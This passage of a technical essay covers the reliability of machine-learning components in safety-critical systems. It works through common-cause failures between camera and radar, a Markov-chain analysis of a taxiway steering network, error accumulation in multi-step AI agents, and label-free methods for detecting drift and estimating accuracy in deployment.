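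Even with a target, the study could not have shown whether the detector was reliable enough, because it estimates a failure rate only for classifying an object when it first appears. A detector also has to locate the object, report it in time and keep track of it. The usual test scores don't supply the missing failure rates. YOLOv3's average precision for the docking cage, a score that combines false alarms and misses, was 0.91 after ordinary training and 0.71 after adversarial training. The drop suggests that adversarial training could make docking riskier, but it doesn't give the probability that the vehicle fails to dock.

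### Two sensors that miss the same obstacle

The port's target is invented, so its engineers can finish the calculation. Suppose the vehicle also has a radar, and an obstacle appears too late for more than one camera image and one radar reading. The port requires fewer than one failure to brake per 1,000 such encounters. The fault tree has an OR gate at the top, because the vehicle fails to brake if the brakes are broken (a 1 in 100,000 chance) or if both sensors miss the obstacle. The camera's classifier misses 4.5% of obstacles and the radar misses 2%.

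If the sensors fail independently, both miss 0.045 × 0.02 = 0.09% of obstacles. Including brake failures raises this to 0.091%, which just meets the target. But if the radar misses 20% of the obstacles that the camera misses, both sensors miss 0.045 × 0.20 = 0.9%, nine times what the port accepts. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which the same condition causes two or more parts to fail. The radar still misses 2% of all obstacles, so testing it alone would not reveal the problem.

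Such a dependence needs no connection between the sensors. In the following invented breakdown, they fail independently within each row:

| Condition | Share of encounters | Camera misses | Radar misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy nights | 5% | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| All other conditions | 95% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.008% |
| All | 100% | 4.5% | 2% | 0.9% |

Nearly all the joint misses happen on rainy nights. If the port parked its vehicles on those nights, both sensors would miss only about one obstacle in 12,000. To find this out, the engineers would have to include rainy nights as a separate event in the fault tree, or calculate the tree separately for each row.

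The two separate miss rates show only that the joint rate is between zero and 2%. It is zero if the radar detects everything the camera misses, and 2% if the camera misses everything the radar misses. Narrowing this range requires recordings of the same obstacles from both sensors. About 2,200 obstacles would give 100 camera misses. If the radar also missed 20 of those, the joint rate would probably be between 0.55% and 1.25%, which is a wide range but entirely above the target.

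Measurements on real software give little reason to assume that failures are independent. In a classic 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran them on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Language models share errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard's questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. Buying a second model from another supplier therefore protects a system less than it seems to.

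The 60% figure indicates how well comparing two models' answers would work as a check, but it doesn't measure how often both models are wrong at the same time. If both are wrong on 2% of questions and agree in 60% of those cases, the comparison misses the error on 1.2% of questions. Like the camera and radar, models that check each other need to be tested together, on the questions they will actually receive.

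### Five images in a row

Now suppose the vehicle has no radar but has time for five camera images, and it fails to stop only if the classifier misses the obstacle in all five. With independent misses, the probability is $0.045^5$, or about 2 in 10 million. If each miss is followed by another with probability 0.8, it is

$$0.045 \times 0.8^4 = 1.8\%,$$

which is about 100,000 times as high. The classifier has the same miss rate per image in both cases. To meet a limit of one failure in 1,000, the probability of a repeated miss would have to be below about 39%.

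Repeated errors are common in practice. In the traffic-sign experiment by Groß, Kläs and colleagues, a majority vote over ten images of a sign lowered the error rate only from 7.89% to 3.69%. If the errors had been independent, at least half of the ten images would have been misclassified in under 0.06% of cases. The vote's actual error rate was more than 60 times that.

The port engineers should therefore measure how often one miss follows another. Suppose they observe 500 misses, each followed by another image, and the classifier misses 400 of those next images. If the 500 cases are independent, the 95% interval for the repeat probability is about 76.5% to 83.5%. The 95% interval for the miss rate is about 3.65% to 5.35%. Combining the low ends and the high ends gives a system failure probability between 1.3% and 2.6%. The confidence that both intervals contain the true values is at least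 90%, rather than 95%, because either interval could be wrong.

This model assumes that the repeat probability stays at 0.8 however many images the classifier has already missed. If the classifier has missed an obstacle four times, it probably can't recognise that obstacle at all, so the chance of a fifth miss may well be higher. If every miss repeated, the vehicle would fail in 4.5% of encounters. Counting complete encounters avoids the assumption, but collecting enough of them takes much longer.

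### When errors change the next input

In the port calculation, the vehicle approaches the obstacle in the same way whatever the classifier reports. But in a steering system, an error in the estimated position turns the vehicle the wrong way, which changes where the next image is taken. Engineers call this a closed loop, and analysing it requires a model of the controller and the vehicle's motion as well as the component's error rates.

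Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analysed an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A neural network called TaxiNet looks at a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. The system fails if the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. The researchers replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities:

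1. *Divide the possible situations into states.* They used five positions and three headings.
2. *Build a confusion matrix.* They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it gave each answer in each true state.
3. *Add the controller and the motion.* The controller has a fixed rule for each estimate, such as turning right when the aircraft seems to be heading left. A simple model of motion then gives the next state.
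4. *Calculate the failure probability.* Together, these steps give the probability of moving from any state to any other. This makes the system a *Markov chain*, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. A program called PRISM adds up the probability of reaching a failure within a given number of moves.

The confusion matrix for the heading shows how uneven the network is:

| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
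|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

An aircraft that starts on the line and heading straight has a 27% chance of turning right on its first move, mostly because TaxiNet so often misclassifies its heading as left. It is then heading right, the heading that TaxiNet classifies least accurately, and has a 4% chance of turning right again and exceeding the limit. The first error makes further errors both more likely and more dangerous, an effect that overall accuracy doesn't measure.

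The published chain is small enough to calculate by hand. After three moves, the aircraft has a 0.9% chance of having left the taxiway and a 1.7% chance of having turned too far. These rates are high for an aircraft, but the model is crude. It treats position and heading errors as independent and divides continuous motion into a few jumps, so the comparison between designs is more trustworthy than the rates.

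Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried a run-time guard, which checks the activity inside the network for patterns that have accompanied large errors. It rejected 17.9% of the images. After a rejection, the system takes another image, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. On the images that passed, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 65.8% for position and from 70% to 76% for heading. By the same hand calculation, the guard cuts the probability of leaving the taxiway to 0.4% and the probability of turning too far to 0.8%.

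The researchers report that the system very rarely gives up, which it does after ten rejections in a row. Their model treats each new image as an independent attempt, so it puts the chance of this at about 3 in 100 million. But if dirt on the lens caused the first rejection, it will probably cause the next nine, so the system would give up more often than the model predicts. Giving up is safe if the aircraft can stop.

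### From a confusion matrix to a range

The entries in a confusion matrix are estimates, so the system's failure probability needs an interval too. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT, which derives a formula for the failure probability with the uncertain entries left as symbols. It then uses the image counts to find an interval for each entry, and searches those intervals for the lowest and highest failure probability. The port's range of 1.3% to 2.6% comes from the same procedure, with a formula simple enough to write down.

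The formula grows quickly as the run gets longer. PRISM could analyse a run of about 30 moves in under a tenth of a second, but FACT could not go beyond three moves within two hours. To reach three moves, the researchers left out every error they had not observed. For example, none of the 629 images from the far right of the taxiway made TaxiNet place the aircraft on the left, but by the $3/b$ rule, the true rate of that error could still be nearly 0.5%. On a shorter run, including the unobserved errors made very little difference to the interval, but this doesn't show that the difference stays small over a long run.

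The intervals also account only for the limited number of images. The analysis assumes that the images represent actual use and that the mix of inputs stays fixed. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) shows that these assumptions can cause large errors. TaxiNet judged the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones, so a single matrix for both would not describe its performance accurately in either condition.

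They therefore build a separate Markov chain for each condition. For a stretch of taxiing in one condition, they calculate two things: the probability $b$ of failing, for each state in which the stretch could begin, and a table $A$ of the probabilities of ending in each safe state. If a bright stretch (1) comes before a dark one (2), the probability of failing somewhere along the way is

$$b_1 + A_1 b_2.$$

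The second term accounts for the aircraft's position at the end of the bright stretch. An aircraft near the edge when it enters the dark is in more danger than one on the centre line, and adding two average failure rates would miss this. The researchers also derive rules that bound the failure probability when the order of the conditions is unknown. The method needs labelled images from every condition, so it could not have helped with the port's fog.

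*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats the perceived position as a function of the true state plus an error, and uses conformal prediction to bound that error. It then calculates every state the vehicle could reach within a set time if the error stays within the bound. If none of these states is dangerous, the vehicle is safe with the stated confidence. But the bound has to hold throughout the run. If it holds with 99% probability at each of 20 moves, and nothing is known about how the errors depend on each other, the confidence for the whole run is only 80%.

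### Chains of AI steps

A language model carrying out a task in many steps fails if any step fails, unlike a set of redundant sensors, which fails only if every sensor does. If each of 20 steps succeeds with probability 98%, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability $0.98^{20}$, or 67%. At 95% per step, the probability is 36%. This calculation assumes that nobody notices or repairs an error and that all steps are equally difficult, which weakens its common use as evidence that long tasks are hopeless for AI agents.

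An agent's ability to repair its errors changes the result most. Suppose an agent that is on track has a 5% chance of going wrong at each step, and one that is off track has a 50% chance of recovering at each step. This is another Markov chain, with two states. After 20 steps, the agent is on track with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%, and a longer task doesn't lower that figure. A programming agent that runs its code and reads the error messages may work somewhat like this. The model doesn't fit an agent that has sent money to the wrong account, because no later step can undo the mistake.

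Checking each step helps less if the checks share the agent's weaknesses. Suppose a checker catches 80% of wrong steps, never rejects a correct one, and lets the agent try again once:

- If the second attempt is as good as the first, each step succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 98.8%, and the whole task with 79%.
- If the difficulty that defeated the first attempt defeats half of the second attempts, the figures are 97% and 54%.

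A language model that checks another's work may also catch well under 80% of the errors, because language models often make the same mistakes.

The simple formula underestimates reliability when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and each step always succeeds in half of the tasks but succeeds 90% of the time in the other half. The average success rate per step is 95%, so the formula predicts that 36% of tasks will succeed. In fact 56% succeed, because the errors are concentrated in the difficult tasks. Correlated failures therefore make a chain of steps more reliable, although they make a system with redundant parts less reliable.

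The formula also leaves out what goes wrong between steps. Zhang and colleagues describe a medical system in which several language-model agents interpret heart scans together. One agent may lose important information when it summarises a patient's data for the next. A general triage agent may classify a heart rate of 140 beats per minute as an emergency, while a paediatric agent classifies it as normal for a newborn. The diagnosis can be wrong even if each agent does its own job correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a more accurate model alone cannot remove such risks. They don't measure how common these failures are, but even rare ones can make a long task much less reliable. If each of the 19 handoffs in a 20-step task has a 1% chance of losing something essential, a success rate of 67% falls to 55%.

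### Why better accuracy may not make the system safer

Suppose engineers at the port retrain the classifier until it misses obstacles only on rainy nights. Its miss rate would fall by a third, from 4.5% to 3%. But the accident rate would barely change, because the radar already detects nearly all the additional obstacles the classifier would find. The rate at which both sensors miss an obstacle would fall only from 0.91% to 0.90%.

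The taxiway system allows a similar experiment on paper. Suppose Boeing's engineers could eliminate one kind of heading error and leave everything else in the published chain unchanged. After three moves, the results would be as follows:

| Heading errors eliminated | Heading accuracy | Turns too far | Leaves the taxiway |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| 744 images heading right but read as straight | 76.7% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
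| 211 images heading right but read as left | 71.9% | 0.02% | 0.3% |

Correcting the 744 images raises accuracy more than three times as much as correcting the 211, but barely affects the risk of turning too far. When TaxiNet classifies a right heading as straight, the aircraft usually still turns back left, because the controller also responds to its position to the right of the line. When it doesn't turn back, it nearly always carries straight on and drifts towards the edge. When TaxiNet classifies a right heading as left, the controller doesn't turn the aircraft back and may turn it further right, but an accuracy score counts both errors equally.

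Păsăreanu and colleagues conclude from their guard that better accuracy translates into better safety, but this held in their case largely because the guard happened to remove many of the most dangerous errors. The share of right headings that TaxiNet read as left fell from 10.7% to 4.8%, which explains the safety gain much better than the six-point rise in heading accuracy. Before paying for a more accurate model, engineers should run its confusion matrix through the model of the whole system.

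### Deciding whether retraining pays

Designers of *self-adaptive systems*, which adjust themselves while running, need an automatic way to judge the value of a better component. *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi, Weyns and Quin, 2021) describes the usual design as a loop that monitors the system and its surroundings, analyses whether a change is needed, plans the best available change and executes it. Comparing the options requires a number for how well the whole system is doing, called its utility.

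Gheibi and Weyns (2022), in *Lifelong Self-Adaptation*, use a network of 15 battery-powered sensors as an example. Every eight minutes, a learned model predicts the energy use and the share of lost messages for 216 possible settings, and the system picks the setting with the highest utility:

$$U = 0.2\,p_{\text{energy}} + 0.8\,p_{\text{loss}}$$

The energy score is 1 below 13 millicoulombs and 0 above 13.4, while the loss score falls evenly from 1 when no messages are lost to 0 when all are. An energy prediction that is wrong by 0.4 millicoulombs, or 3%, can therefore reduce utility as much as losing an extra quarter of all messages. But an error doesn't reduce utility if the same setting still ranks first.

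Noise from nearby construction can suddenly make the model's predictions worse. Gheibi and Weyns add a second loop that updates the model when it detects a statistically significant change in the data. Such a change can still be too small or too brief to justify retraining.

To decide whether to retrain, the system has to compare the expected gain with the utility lost during retraining. In an invented example, the outdated model picks settings that lose 20% of messages, and a retrained one would pick settings that lose only 10%. With energy use below the limit, retraining would raise utility from 0.84 to 0.92, a gain of 0.08 per cycle. If the network has to run on a cautious setting with a utility of 0.6 for ten cycles while the model retrains, it loses 2.4. The gain then takes a further 30 cycles, or four hours, to make up this loss. Retraining is worthwhile if the construction work will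 last for weeks, but not if it will end this afternoon.

In *Self-adapting Machine Learning-based Systems via a Probabilistic Model Checking Framework* (2024), Casimiro, Soares and colleagues built this comparison into a fraud-detection system. They predicted how much retraining would improve the classifier and, separately, how that improvement would affect the whole system. The resulting decisions were closer to the best possible ones than those made by simpler rules, such as retraining at regular intervals.

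Adapting a safety-critical system also requires new evidence. Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues (2019), in *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, require a self-adaptive system to update its safety argument before it operates in any way the old argument doesn't cover. In the port, a retrained classifier would need its own miss rate, a new measurement of how often the radar misses the same obstacles, and further test encounters. If the assessor is already 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the 240 further tests take 12 days at 20 encounters a day. At 80% confidence, the 2,190 tests take more than three months, and parking the vehicles on rainy nights may well be cheaper.

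## Monitoring performance when correct answers are missing

Retraining the port's classifier pays only if its performance has fallen, but once the vehicle is at work, nobody labels its images. The engineers still have the images and the classifier's scores. From these they can try to find out whether the inputs have changed and whether performance has fallen. One can happen without the other:

| | Miss rate unchanged | Miss rate higher |
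|---|---|---|
| Images look the same | Ordinary operation | The port decides that vehicles must also stop for hoses |
| Images look different | Workers repaint the quay | More of the work moves to the night |

A test that compares only images would raise an alarm over the new paint and none over the new rule about hoses.

### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A two-sample test, which Gao and colleagues used to compare language models' answers, also works for images. If each image is reduced to one number, such as its brightness, engineers commonly use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It calculates the share of reference images and the share of new images at or below each brightness level, then uses the largest gap between the two shares. Night images make up 10% of the port's reference set and about half of the images in use, so the gap is about 40 percentage points. With thirty new images,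 the test would detect this gap about 95% of the time.

However, an image has thousands of pixels, and testing each one separately would cause many false alarms unless every test were very strict. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways to summarise images before testing them. They altered two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), for instance by adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class.

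The best method overall used the scores of an ordinary classifier. It ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the scores for each of the ten classes and raised an alarm if any test showed a difference at the 0.5% level. This level is 5% divided by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction), which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

This method detected 47% of the changes with 100 new images and 79% with 10,000. Testing the raw pixels detected 36% and 72%, respectively. Rabanser and colleagues also trained a *domain classifier* to tell old images from new ones. It detected only 21% of the changes with 100 images but 67% with 10,000. When changes affected a tenth of the images, even the best method detected only 25% of them with 100 images.

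A general test can also be poor at detecting changes where the errors occur. Suppose the port's classifier has low confidence in 1.7% of the reference images and 3.5% of the new ones, and the two sets differ by less at every other confidence threshold. With 10,000 images in each set, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects only gaps of at least about 1.9 percentage points, so it would miss this change even though the share of low-confidence images has doubled. A test that compares only the two shares would detect it easily, because the difference is eight times its standard error.

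### Testing every day

If the engineers run a test at the 5% level every day and nothing changes, they have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. Sequential tests limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. One kind works like a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose 2% of the reference images have low confidence and the engineers want to know if that share has doubled:

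1. They start with a stake of 1 and sample images from the vehicle one at a time.
2. If an image has low confidence, they multiply the stake by 0.04/0.02, which is 2. Otherwise they multiply it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98.
3. They raise an alarm if the stake ever reaches 20.

If nothing has changed, the expected stake stays at 1, because 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is therefore at most one in twenty, however long the engineers continue. If the share has doubled, the alarm comes after about 400 images on average. The calculation assumes independent images, so the engineers should sample one every few minutes rather than use consecutive frames.

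*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) reports experiments in which a betting test of this kind raised no false alarms. The test took about 20% longer to detect a change than repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence interval, a method that doesn't control false alarms. That delay seems acceptable for a fleet that runs for years.

### How weakly drift predicts lost accuracy

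Tests for changes in the inputs can raise alarms about changes that don't harm the classifier's performance, even when the tests' false alarm rate is controlled. Rabanser and colleagues found two examples in well-known datasets. COIL-100 contains photographs of 100 objects from all sides. When the old images showed each object from one half of the circle around it and the new images from the other half, the tests detected the difference, but the classifier did just as well. The tests also detected a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers usually treat as samples from the same source. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, but the difference did no noticeable harm to performance.

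Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new and checking the model's accuracy on them. This requires far fewer labels than a full test. But the most unusual images may be harder than the rest, so accuracy on them is more useful as a warning than as an estimate of overall accuracy.

Companies nevertheless monitor drift because they can measure it immediately. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, write that measures of drift and data quality correlate only weakly with lost performance. They cite two earlier studies of how engineers monitor models but give no figure for the correlation. Their explanation is plausible. A model may barely use a whole group of columns that has gone missing, yet depend heavily on another column that is slightly out of date.

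### Tests that look only for harmful change

Some newer tests monitor an estimate of the error in place of the true error. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), Amoukou and colleagues (2024) train an error estimator and apply a sequential test to its output. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) checks whether the model's error, averaged since monitoring began, has risen too much. This average responds slowly to a late change. If the port's miss rate jumped from 1.7% to 4.5% after 10,000 images, the average would be only 1.95% after another 1,000.

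Other tests use the fact that a model can change its answers more easily on unfamiliar inputs. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents such a method, with a proof that it detects harmful shifts under certain assumptions. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, adapt the idea to models such as TabPFN, which classify the rows of a table after reading labelled examples as part of their input. Their test, CALD, has five steps:

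1. Set aside some labelled reference rows, called the anchor.
2. Take a batch of other reference rows and record the model's answers.
3. Briefly retrain the last part of the model so that it answers the anchor rows correctly but contradicts its own recorded answers on the batch. Record how large the error on the anchor rows remains.
4. Restore the original model and repeat with many other reference batches.
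5. Do the same with a batch from deployment. Raise an alarm if the remaining anchor error is lower than nearly all of those from the reference batches.

A low error is the warning sign because the model can more easily contradict its own answers in step 3 when the batch is unfamiliar and its predictions on it are uncertain. If the batch resembles the anchor rows, contradicting those answers also makes the model's answers on the anchor rows worse.

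On 14 datasets, CALD detected harmful shifts as well as or better than 15 other methods, and it was much less prone to alarms over harmless ones. With $K$ reference batches and a test level of $\alpha$, its false-alarm rate is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha + 1/(K+1)$, or 6% for 99 batches and a 5% level, but only when the inputs have not changed at all. The evidence that CALD ignores harmless changes comes only from the experiments. The guarantee also doesn't cover the paper's main comparison, where Nguyen and colleagues tuned a setting using batches they knew to be shifted.

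They also prove that the anchor error falls when the shift is severe enough, but none of the ten benchmarks they checked met the condition for the proof. On nine of the ten, the conflict between the two goals weakened under the shift, as their explanation predicts. The explanation also suggests that the method could miss some errors, because if a model is confidently wrong about the new inputs, its answers would probably be hard to change, just as they are on familiar inputs.

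### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The port engineers can't tell from an alarm whether the miss rate is now 2% or 10%. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to estimate a classifier's accuracy from its confidence. Each method uses labelled reference data to relate confidence to accuracy and assumes the relation still holds. In this example, the port figures are invented and, for now, all the new images show an obstacle, as the reference images do.

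*Average calibrated confidence.* The engineers adjust the confidence scores, for instance by temperature scaling, until their average on the reference images equals the accuracy on those images, 98.3%. They then average the adjusted scores over the new images. If that average is 97%, the estimated miss rate is 3%.

*Difference of confidences.* Here the engineers leave the scores unchanged and subtract the overconfidence measured on the reference images from the average confidence on the new images. If the average confidence on the reference images is 99.1%, it is 0.8 points above the actual accuracy of 98.3%. If the average confidence on the new images is 97.6%, the estimated accuracy is 96.8% and the estimated miss rate is 3.2%.

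*Fitted threshold.* This method, from Garg and colleagues (2022), counts low-confidence answers instead of averaging:

1. Calculate the error rate on the reference images. The port's classifier missed 170 of 10,000, or 1.7%.
2. Sort the reference images by confidence and set the threshold just above the 170th-lowest value, so that 1.7% of the images fall below it.
3. Count the new images below the same threshold. If 3.5% fall below it, the estimated miss rate is 3.5%.

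The 170 reference images below the threshold may not be the same 170 that the classifier missed. The method only matches the two counts, which can cause errors when conditions change. Suppose 113 of the images below the threshold are from the day and 57 from the night, but the classifier actually missed 90 by day and 80 at night. The method then estimates a miss rate of 1.26% by day instead of 1%, and 5.7% at night instead of 8%. These errors cancel out in the reference set, but not in the port, where half the obstacles appear at night. The method's estimate for the port is the average of 1.26% and 5.7%, or 3.5%, while reweighting the known misses gave 4.5%. Fitting separate thresholds for day and night would also give 4.5%.

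In practice the engineers don't know which of the new images show an obstacle. If they did, they could count the misses without the method, because every "clear" answer on those images would be a miss. To use the method on ordinary footage, they would have to add images of empty tarmac to the reference set, and they would get a single error rate that combines misses and false alarms. Because few images show an obstacle, a small drop in false alarms could hide a rise in misses.

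### Why the estimates tend to be too optimistic

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that separate real targets from background echoes. These detectors tend to become overconfident when the background changes, so their average confidence exceeds their accuracy. The threshold method is less sensitive to extreme scores, but it still fails if the relation between confidence and errors changes.

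Zang and colleagues propose comparing the detector's output probabilities with the mix of correct answers in the training data. If 20% of the training echoes were targets but the detector now assigns targets a total probability of only 12%, it may be missing some. In their experiments on a public radar dataset, this method consistently gave better estimates than other label-free methods. But if the traffic simply contains fewer targets than before, the method would presumably underestimate the detector's performance.

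### Agreement between models

Another approach is to train a second model on the same data with a different seed and count how often the two disagree on new inputs. As Zang and colleagues point out, this count leaves out the errors both models make, so it can underestimate the error rate.

If the two models miss fractions $e_1$ and $e_2$ of the obstacle images, and $b$ is the fraction that both miss, they disagree on $e_1 + e_2 - 2b$ of those images. For example, if each model misses 4.5% and half of those misses are shared, they disagree on 4.5% of the images, which happens to equal each model's miss rate. If they share 80% of their misses, they disagree on only 1.8%, and if their misses are independent, on 8.6%. Measuring how many misses they share requires labels.

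*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek et al., 2022) uses many models instead of two. On many benchmarks, if both axes are rescaled, the models' accuracies on new data plotted against their accuracies on old data lie close to a straight line. Baek and colleagues found that in these cases the agreement between pairs of models lies on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so an engineer can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to predict accuracy on the new data.

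For example, ignoring the rescaling, suppose one pair of models agrees on 96% of the old images and 90% of the new ones, and another pair on 90% and 80%. The line through these points predicts that a model with 93% accuracy on the old images has 85% on the new ones. This method corrects for shared errors only while the regularity holds, and it requires several models.

### MOVAL

A single correction for all classes can hide errors in the rare ones, much as the port's single threshold hid errors at night. Models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one. Li and colleagues therefore fit a separate temperature, difference or threshold for each class the model predicts. Their tool, MOVAL, also combines several measures of confidence, because the highest score alone doesn't show how the model divides its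 remaining confidence among the other classes.

They tested it on six tasks in 6,572 settings. Three tasks were classification: two unbalanced collections of small photographs and a set of skin lesions. In the other three, a model had to outline the heart, the prostate or damaged brain tissue in medical scans. The changes included artificial distortions as well as real images from other hospitals and scanners. For classification, the average errors in the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, were as follows:

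| Method | Photographs, 10 classes | Photographs, 100 classes | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, uncorrected | 32.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Average confidence after temperature scaling | 6.5 | 6.1 | 11.0 |
| Difference of confidences | 11.7 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| Fitted threshold | 4.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Temperature scaling, then fitted threshold | 5.0 | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| The same, fitted for each class | 2.8 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
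| MOVAL's combination | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

Li and colleagues report that MOVAL cut the estimation error by 43% in real-world classification. This figure appears to refer to skin lesions, where the error fell from 6.9 to 3.9 points. Across the three classification tasks, the reduction was 36%. Part of the gain on skin lesions may come from the choice of confidence measure, because the ordinary threshold method already had an error of 4.9 points when it used a measure called energy.

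The gains were larger for outlining. For this task, the researchers estimated the F1 score, which combines the share of marked pixels that are correct with the share of correct pixels that the model marked. The estimation error fell by 51% for two-dimensional images, from 7.1 to 3.4 points, and by 52% for three-dimensional ones, from 16.1 to 7.7.

The relevant measure for the port is sensitivity, the share of obstacles that the classifier recognises. MOVAL's estimates of sensitivity in the classification tasks were off by 15.8 points on average, compared with 19.4 for the best existing method. The errors would probably be smaller for a classifier that makes few mistakes, but the engineers need to distinguish a miss rate of 1.7% from one of 4.5%, a difference of only 2.8 points. Performance on rare classes is also hard to estimate. When a test contained only the two rarest of the ten kinds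 of photograph, fitting the corrections for each class reduced the error in the estimated accuracy only from 27.0 points to 21.7.

Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes in how images are taken, such as a new scanner. They warn against relying on it if the patient population differs or if experts have begun to label cases differently. Its estimates of precision, the share of alarms that are correct, are less reliable than its other estimates. After a severe change, the relation between confidence and correctness may no longer hold. Li and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample when this happens, and treat strong disagreement between the confidence measures as a sign that it has.

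### The churn case

MOVAL works best when the way data is recorded changes but the population doesn't, and importance weighting works in the opposite case. Leest and colleagues show what happens when an engineer assumes the wrong kind of change.

Their example uses public data from a music streaming service. A model predicts which customers won't renew within 30 days after their subscription expires. It predicts this seven days before expiry, so the correct answer is known only 37 days later. One of its main inputs is how much each customer has been listening.

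Suppose recorded listening falls. Customers may really be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or the software may have failed to match customers to their listening records and entered zeros instead, in which case those customers are as likely to stay as before. The model receives similar inputs in both cases, but the correct answers differ.

Leest and colleagues simulated both causes. For the change in behaviour, they included more customers with low activity. For the failed join, they set the listening figures of a random half of the customers to zero. They then estimated the model's F1 score in three ways and compared the estimates with the true score. The average errors over 30 repetitions were:

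| Simulated change | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting makes the labelled reference data resemble the new data by giving more weight to customers with low activity. This is right if customers have really become less active. But after a failed join, it uses customers who had stopped listening and were likely to leave to represent active customers whose records are missing.

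Optimal transport matches one set of data to another with the smallest total change. Here it pairs new customers with labelled reference customers, on the assumption that the labels still apply although the recorded figures have changed. That assumption is right for the failed join. If customers have really lost interest, the assumption is wrong, and the method matches them with people who were happy to stay.

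When both changes happened together, each method did worse than assuming that the F1 score had not changed. The two changes may have moved the score in opposite directions and partly cancelled out, which would explain why that assumption worked so well. An engineer with only the recorded listening figures could not have known which method to choose.

### Reproducing the fault on labelled data

The remedy that Leest and colleagues propose is to find out what went wrong in the pipeline and repeat it on data with known answers:

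1. *Identify the fault.* Compare the pipeline's own records for the reference period and the current one. These might reveal, for example, that a join now fails for half of the customers.
2. *Reproduce it.* Make the same join fail for half of the labelled reference customers, and fill the gaps exactly as the live system does.
3. *Account for the population.* Reweight the reference customers to match the current ones, using only features that the fault did not affect.
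4. *Test the model.* Run it on the altered reference data and score its answers against the known labels, using the weights.

To estimate how much a repair would help, they run the test again without that fault and compare the two scores.

The port could use the same method. Suppose a software update makes half of the daytime images too dark. Reweighting by brightness would treat them as night images and assign them a miss rate of 8%, although the classifier may miss obstacles more or less often in darkened day images than in real night images. If the engineers can identify the update from the log, they can darken half of the daytime reference images in the same way and count how many obstacles the classifier misses.

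All of this depends on records that many systems don't keep for each prediction:

- whether a field was missing and whether each join succeeded;
- how old the stored data were, and how far the processing of new events had fallen behind;
- the original values before conversion, such as the payment code that the software translated into a payment type;
- the version of the software that calculated each feature.

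Weighting the population also requires some features that the fault did not affect. If activity figures are out of date, an engineer can reweight by age and country, but this won't detect a drop in activity among customers of the same age and country.

Leest and colleagues tested the method on 15 datasets with simulated faults, and it generally gave the most accurate estimates. For missing data in the churn case, its average error in F1 was 0.07, compared with 0.10 for importance weighting, 0.16 for optimal transport and 0.11 for assuming no change. For the same kind of fault in a set of loan data, assuming no change was slightly better. In the main experiments, the researchers assumed that engineers had identified the faults correctly. When the researchers combined four faults and left some unidentified, the estimates became less accurate but were still useful.

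They also followed the churn model through 12 weeks with five simulated faults and found that the size of a fault can be a poor indicator of its importance. In week 6, a join failed for a large share of customers, but repairing it would hardly have improved the F1 score. Repairing a changed payment code would have helped most. In week 9, correcting an error in currency units would have helped most, but without the population weights the test predicted that it would do slight harm. By week 12, replacing the outdated listening figures would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have found fewer of the customers who were about to leave.

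### Two worlds with the same inputs

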